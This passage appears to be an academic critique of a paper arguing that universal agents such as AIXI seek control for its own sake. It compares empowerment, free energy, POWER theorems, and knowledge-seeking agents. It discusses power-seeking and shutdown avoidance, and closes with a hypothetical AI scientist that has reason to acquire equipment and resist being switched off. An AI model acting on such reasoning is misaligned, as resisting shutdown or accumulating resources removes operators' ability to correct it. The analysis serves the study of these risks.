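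Hayashi and Takahashi bridge this gap by saying that maximizing reward "often requires" states in which the agent can maintain or expand its control. That may well be true, but it describes an instrumental motive. Control is also instrumental in their example of two regions, where they explain the preference for the region with more control by its greater potential for discovering valuable strategies. AIXI already takes those strategies into account if they would bring more reward later, and otherwise its rule doesn't favour either region.

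Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual and list three idealized assumptions: the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, it has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can approximate empowerment tractably. The fork satisfies all three, since the agent knows its environment and anyone can calculate the empowerment of both places exactly. Relaxing these assumptions would make the argument more realistic, but it still wouldn't give the agent a reason to go right.

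### Adding a real empowerment bonus

A natural repair is to reward the agent for empowerment directly, as Mohamed and Rezende did. If each bit of empowerment adds β to the reward per step, the workshop is worth 0.5 + 2β, and the agent prefers it to the room whenever β is above 0.2. With β = 0.3, the workshop scores 1.1 and the room 0.9. This agent seeks control for its own sake, but it gives up 0.4 of the original reward per step to get it, which AIXI would not do.

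Hayashi and Takahashi want the agent to recover AIXI's policy eventually, and suggest that it could reduce the weight of the empowerment term over time so that external reward comes to dominate. Suppose the agent chose again at every step, with β = 1/t at step t. It would choose the workshop for the first four steps, be indifferent at the fifth, and choose the room from then on. The drive for control would aid exploration early on and fade as the agent came to resemble AIXI.

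If the choice at the fork is permanent, the bonus may fade too late to keep the agent out of the workshop. With γ = 0.9, the fading bonuses have a discounted average of about 0.51, so the workshop scores about 1.01 and the agent locks itself in. It then earns 0.5 per step forever. The gap in Equation 31 would still be zero, because the equation compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history and is therefore locked in the same workshop. An agent can therefore satisfy the convergence theorem and still earn much less than AIXI would have earned from the beginning.

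An agent could have both properties because AIXI's definition leaves open how to choose between actions of exactly equal value. A designer could make the agent choose whichever action leads to more empowerment, and the result would still be AIXI, with a slight intrinsic preference for control. But a version that prefers less control would earn just as much reward. A small permanent bonus for empowerment works similarly when values are close. With β = 0.01, the agent would give up at most 0.02 of reward per step for 2 extra bits of empowerment, and it would still go left at the fork.

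### Free energy

Hayashi and Takahashi's other main claim is that AIXI's decision criterion is "mathematically equivalent" to minimizing expected variational free energy, as agents do in active inference. In this theory, an agent has a model of the hidden causes behind its percepts. Calculating the exact probabilities of those causes is usually too hard, so the agent uses an approximation. Its variational free energy is

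−log p(percept) + KL(approximation ‖ exact probabilities of the causes given the percept)

The first term is called surprise. If the agent's model gave a percept a probability of 0.25, the surprise is 2 bits, and an approximation error of 0.5 bits brings the free energy to 2.5 bits. The agent can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting to receive the percepts its model predicts. To plan, it estimates the free energy each course of action would lead to.

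In Equation 25, Hayashi and Takahashi define free energy as the KL divergence of a model q from the true distribution p. Both are distributions over the agent's next actions z and the resulting history h′. Equation 26 multiplies q(h′ | z) by q(z | h′), but the model's joint distribution is q(h′ | z) multiplied by q(z). Equation 26 also drops a term for the randomness of the environment.

The lamp from the previous section shows why this matters. The agent switches it on or off with equal probability, and a perfect model predicts with certainty that "on" leaves it lit and "off" leaves it dark. Then q(h′ | z) and q(z | h′) are both 1 for "on, lit" and both 1 for "off, dark". Their product sums to 2 over the possible cases, so it is not a probability distribution. Equation 25 gives a free energy of 0, as it should for a perfect model. Equation 26 gives −ln 2, about −0.69 nats, although a KL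 divergence cannot be negative.

The discrepancy of 0.69 nats equals the mutual information between the agent's action and the lamp. With a perfect model, Equation 25 is zero in every state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer states where it has more control. Equation 26 rewards control only because of the faulty substitution. Equation 28 then introduces KL(π\* ‖ ζ) by treating policies as decoders again.

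Equations 25 to 30 also contain no term for reward. Suppose one button always pays 1 and another always pays 0. A perfect model predicts both outcomes with certainty, so neither is surprising, and free energy as defined in Equation 25 is zero for both. AIXI, however, presses the button that pays 1. To establish the claimed equivalence, Hayashi and Takahashi would need to connect these equations to AIXI's values, and they do not.

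Active inference does have a standard way to represent goals. The designer specifies a distribution of preferred percepts, and can make a percept with reward r preferred in proportion to exp(c × r), where c sets the strength of the preference. If the agent's beliefs about hidden causes are exact, its expected free energy for one step is then

a constant − c × expected reward − expected information gain

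where information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about those causes. Minimizing this maximizes a mixture of reward and information. Suppose one option pays 0.9 and teaches the agent nothing, while another pays 0.5 and reveals the result of a coin toss that has no effect on any later reward. Learning the result is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With c = 1, the second option scores 1.19 against 0.9, so this agent chooses it. AIXI takes the 0.9, since it values information only for the reward it might bring later. The two agents agree here once c exceeds about 1.73, when reward outweighs curiosity.

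## Control, average optimal value and knowledge as different aims

Hayashi and Takahashi describe the intrinsic motive for seeking power both as a drive for control and as curiosity, but these are different aims. Empowerment measures control, while information gain measures curiosity. A third quantity, POWER, from the best-known theorems about power-seeking, measures how well an agent could do at many different goals. Raising one of these quantities can lower another.

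### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent always knows which state the world is in and each state carries a reward. To measure the power of a state s, Turner and colleagues take many possible reward functions R, find the best value the agent could achieve from s under each one, and average the results:

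POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of starting in s and acting optimally for R, and γ is the discount per step. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a sum of rewards into an average per step.

In the previous section's example, an agent chooses permanently between a sealed room with one possible state and a workshop with four. Suppose each of the five states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER in the room is then 1/2, the average reward of its only state. In the workshop the agent can stay in the best of the four states, so POWER is the average of the highest of four rewards, which is 4/5. A patient agent chooses the option with the higher long-run reward. Each of the five states is equally likely to be the best,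 so choosing the workshop is optimal with probability 4/5.

Empowerment is also higher in the workshop than in the room, at 2 bits against 0. If the workshop had 16 states, its empowerment would double to 4 bits, while its POWER would rise only from 0.8 to about 0.94, because extra options add little to POWER when the agent already has a good one.

### The orbit argument

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. Turner and colleagues wanted a more general result, so they take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. In the previous section, the room had a reward of 0.9 and each of the four workshop states had a reward of 0.5. These rewards can be arranged in five ways. The 0.9 is in the room in one of them and in the workshop in the other four, so going right is optimal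 in four out of five.

The general proof takes any reward function that makes going left strictly better and swaps the room's reward with that of one workshop state. The workshop then contains the highest reward, so going right is better. Different reward functions remain different after the same swap, so in any orbit, those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

Proposition 6.9 generalizes this. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of the futures available after another, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the second set of futures into part of the first. Then, for most reward functions, the first action leads to at least as much POWER, provided the agent can't return to its starting point after the second. The first action is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided these two actions are the only ways into the states they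 lead to. "Most" means that, in each orbit, the statement holds for at least as many members as it fails for.

Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, which depends only on the states they keep visiting forever. If one set of such long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then most reward functions make the agent at least as likely to end up in the first set. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it when they have several alternatives. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, most reward functions favour another direction when going left would kill the player, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

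The theorems allow exceptions. When the reward in the room is 0.9, going left is optimal, which is the one case in five where the agent prefers fewer options. Hayashi and Takahashi's claim covers every universal agent, whatever its rewards, so one such case is a counterexample.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In their Appendix A, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is the better measure, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Suppose an agent at a hub must step into one of two side rooms and then come back. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, when it could be in either room, and 0 for an even number, when it must be at the hub. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the number of steps grows. With the same random rewards as before, POWER approaches 7/12 for a patient agent, because the agent spends half its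 time at the hub (average reward 1/2) and half in the better room (average reward 2/3).

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can ignore choices made along the way. Suppose a traveller picks one of two trains and then stays at one of two hotels. If each train serves a different hotel, there are two possible journeys. If both trains serve both hotels, there are four. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases because the traveller can end up at either hotel. But only in the second case can the traveller always combine their favourite train with their favourite hotel. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring control over the whole sequence of states might fix this.

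POWER doesn't always predict what an agent will do, either. In an example in Appendix B, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of the three. POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second. But with probability 2/3, the best final state is one of those two, and the first action is a detour to it. The action that leads to more POWER is therefore optimal with probability only 1/3.

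### Limits and critics

The theorems cover fully observed environments with finitely many states. AIXI receives only percepts, and it has infinitely many histories because they never repeat.

POWER also becomes uninformative if each state includes a record of every past action. Each of the four buttons in the sealed room then leads to a new state, because pressing it changes the record. If every new state gets its own independent random reward, the agent faces the same endlessly branching tree in the room as in the workshop, and POWER is the same everywhere. AIXI's histories contain such a record, so POWER over full histories is as uninformative as empowerment over full histories. The original values return if rewards depend only on where the agent is, so whether power is useful for "most goals" depends on which goals one counts.

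The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe, though he doesn't dispute the mathematics. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that they assume nothing about an agent's designers. A good reward function may have many bad rearrangements, but designers don't choose among them at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. That person isn't just lucky to lack the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more bad rearrangements, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

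Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the orbit argument, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions. A dial with 20 settings would have the same effect in the sealed room. The room would then have 20 of the 24 final states, and going left would be optimal with probability 5/6. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would treat the dial's settings as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either. Empowerment has the same weakness, since the dial would raise the room's empowerment to about 4.3 bits, more than twice the workshop's.

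Turner and colleagues concede that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The remaining disagreement is about how often training produces goals that the designers did not intend, which the theorems don't address. Keeping options open also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

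Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, extend the argument from optimal policies to other ways of making decisions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time and considers agents that value final outcomes in some unknown way. He measures power by the range of probabilities they can give those outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more.

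However, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The two agents would choose different options, so no single ranking predicts both choices. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

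### Agents that seek only knowledge

Curiosity has its own universal agents. Laurent Orseau introduced one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Its only goal is to explore its world, so it doesn't need anyone to give it rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. Both use AIXI's environment mixture ξ but replace the reward with a different quantity:

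Entropy-seeking: the expected value of −log ξ(percepts | actions)

Information-seeking: the expected value of log [ν(percepts | actions) / ξ(percepts | actions)]

Here ν is a possible environment, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it. An entropy-seeking agent seeks percepts it can't predict, while an information-seeking agent seeks percepts that will change its beliefs about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses this information gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the percepts minus their entropy afterwards.

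A coin that the agent knows to be fair separates the two. Every environment it considers possible gives heads a probability of 1/2, so ξ does too. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but ν/ξ is always 1, and its logarithm is 0. Compare this with a card that has an unknown 0 or 1 printed on it:

| Percept | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any toss of the fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| First look at the card | 1 bit | 1 bit |
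| Second look at the card | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An entropy-seeking agent could watch the coin forever, while an information-seeking agent has no reason to. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, shows this difference in a simulated grid with a source of random noise next to the starting position. The entropy-seeking agents stay and watch the noise, while the information-seeking agent explores normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, prove that their information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that estimating information gain requires tracking the probabilities of many possible environments, which is hard for video games or robots.

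Information gain and empowerment are both mutual information, but between different variables. Information gain measures how much the percepts reveal about the environment, while empowerment measures how much they could reveal about the agent's actions. For example, suppose the sealed room has a screen that shows ten unknown bits whatever the agent does, and the agent already knows everything about the workshop.

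| | Sealed room with screen | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Information gain | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Before looking at the screen, the agent considers 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages equally likely. Afterwards it knows which one is correct, so it has gained 10 bits. An information-seeking agent therefore goes left, where it has no control, while an empowerment-seeking agent goes right and learns nothing.

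Control over percepts can even replace learning. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. If an agent can choose any of 16 percepts this way, its empowerment is 4 bits. But it already knows what it will see, so it learns nothing about the world outside the box. It doesn't control that world either, so high empowerment need not mean power over people or other agents.

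Hayashi and Takahashi introduced empowerment because a learning agent needs a reason to explore, but information gain provides a more direct one. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise maximizes reward. With suitable discounting, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, which is not true of AIXI. At the fork with the screen, an empowerment bonus would steer the agent away from the only place where it could learn anything.

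Thorough exploration is also dangerous for the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under a further assumption, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Intrinsic and instrumental motives

Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their account with that of Turner and colleagues and with earlier work by Michael Cohen and others. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent an instrumental incentive to gain power, so that it can intervene in how it receives its reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that a universal agent would seek control even without "an immediate reward advantage".

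But AIXI also values later reward, so it need not be indifferent in the paper's example of two regions with the same short-term reward. Suppose the low-control region gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The high-control region also gives 0.5 at first, but then the agent can choose among four levers, one of which gives 1 per step and the others 0. The agent doesn't know which lever gives the reward, so it tries them in turn. With γ = 0.9, the levers have a discounted average value of (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/4, or about 0.86. AIXI therefore chooses the high-control region, but only because it expects more reward there.

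An example that isolates an intrinsic motive would need the two regions to give equal rewards at every later step too. Suppose every lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent knows this. AIXI is then indifferent between the regions, and so is an information-seeking agent, because it has nothing to learn in either. Only an agent that values control itself prefers the region with the levers. Hayashi and Takahashi's example doesn't isolate this motive, because their low-control region also offers less information, so curiosity alone could explain the choice.

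An agent can value knowledge for its own sake and want control only as a means to it. Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. Orseau and colleagues prove that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Tarsney argues that knowledge can also be a means to control, since free information never reduces what an agent can bring about, and that agents with almost any goal therefore have a reason to acquire it.

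This supports a version of Hayashi and Takahashi's warning about an AI scientist whose only goal is truth. Suppose the scientist has ten samples, each revealing one unknown bit when tested, and can test one per day. If its operators plan to shut it down after three days, it will learn 3 bits. With a second testing machine, it would learn 6. If it prevented the shutdown, it would learn all 10. So an agent whose only goal is knowledge may have a reason to acquire equipment and resist being switched off, even if control is not one of its goals.

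The motive still affects what the operators could do. Once the scientist has tested every sample, it has no use for the machines, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment would want to keep them. A real scientist might never run out of questions, so the two agents could behave alike for a long time. But if the operators showed the scientist all ten results on a screen, it would have nothing left to gain from the machines or from staying on, while an empowerment-seeking agent would want both as much as before.
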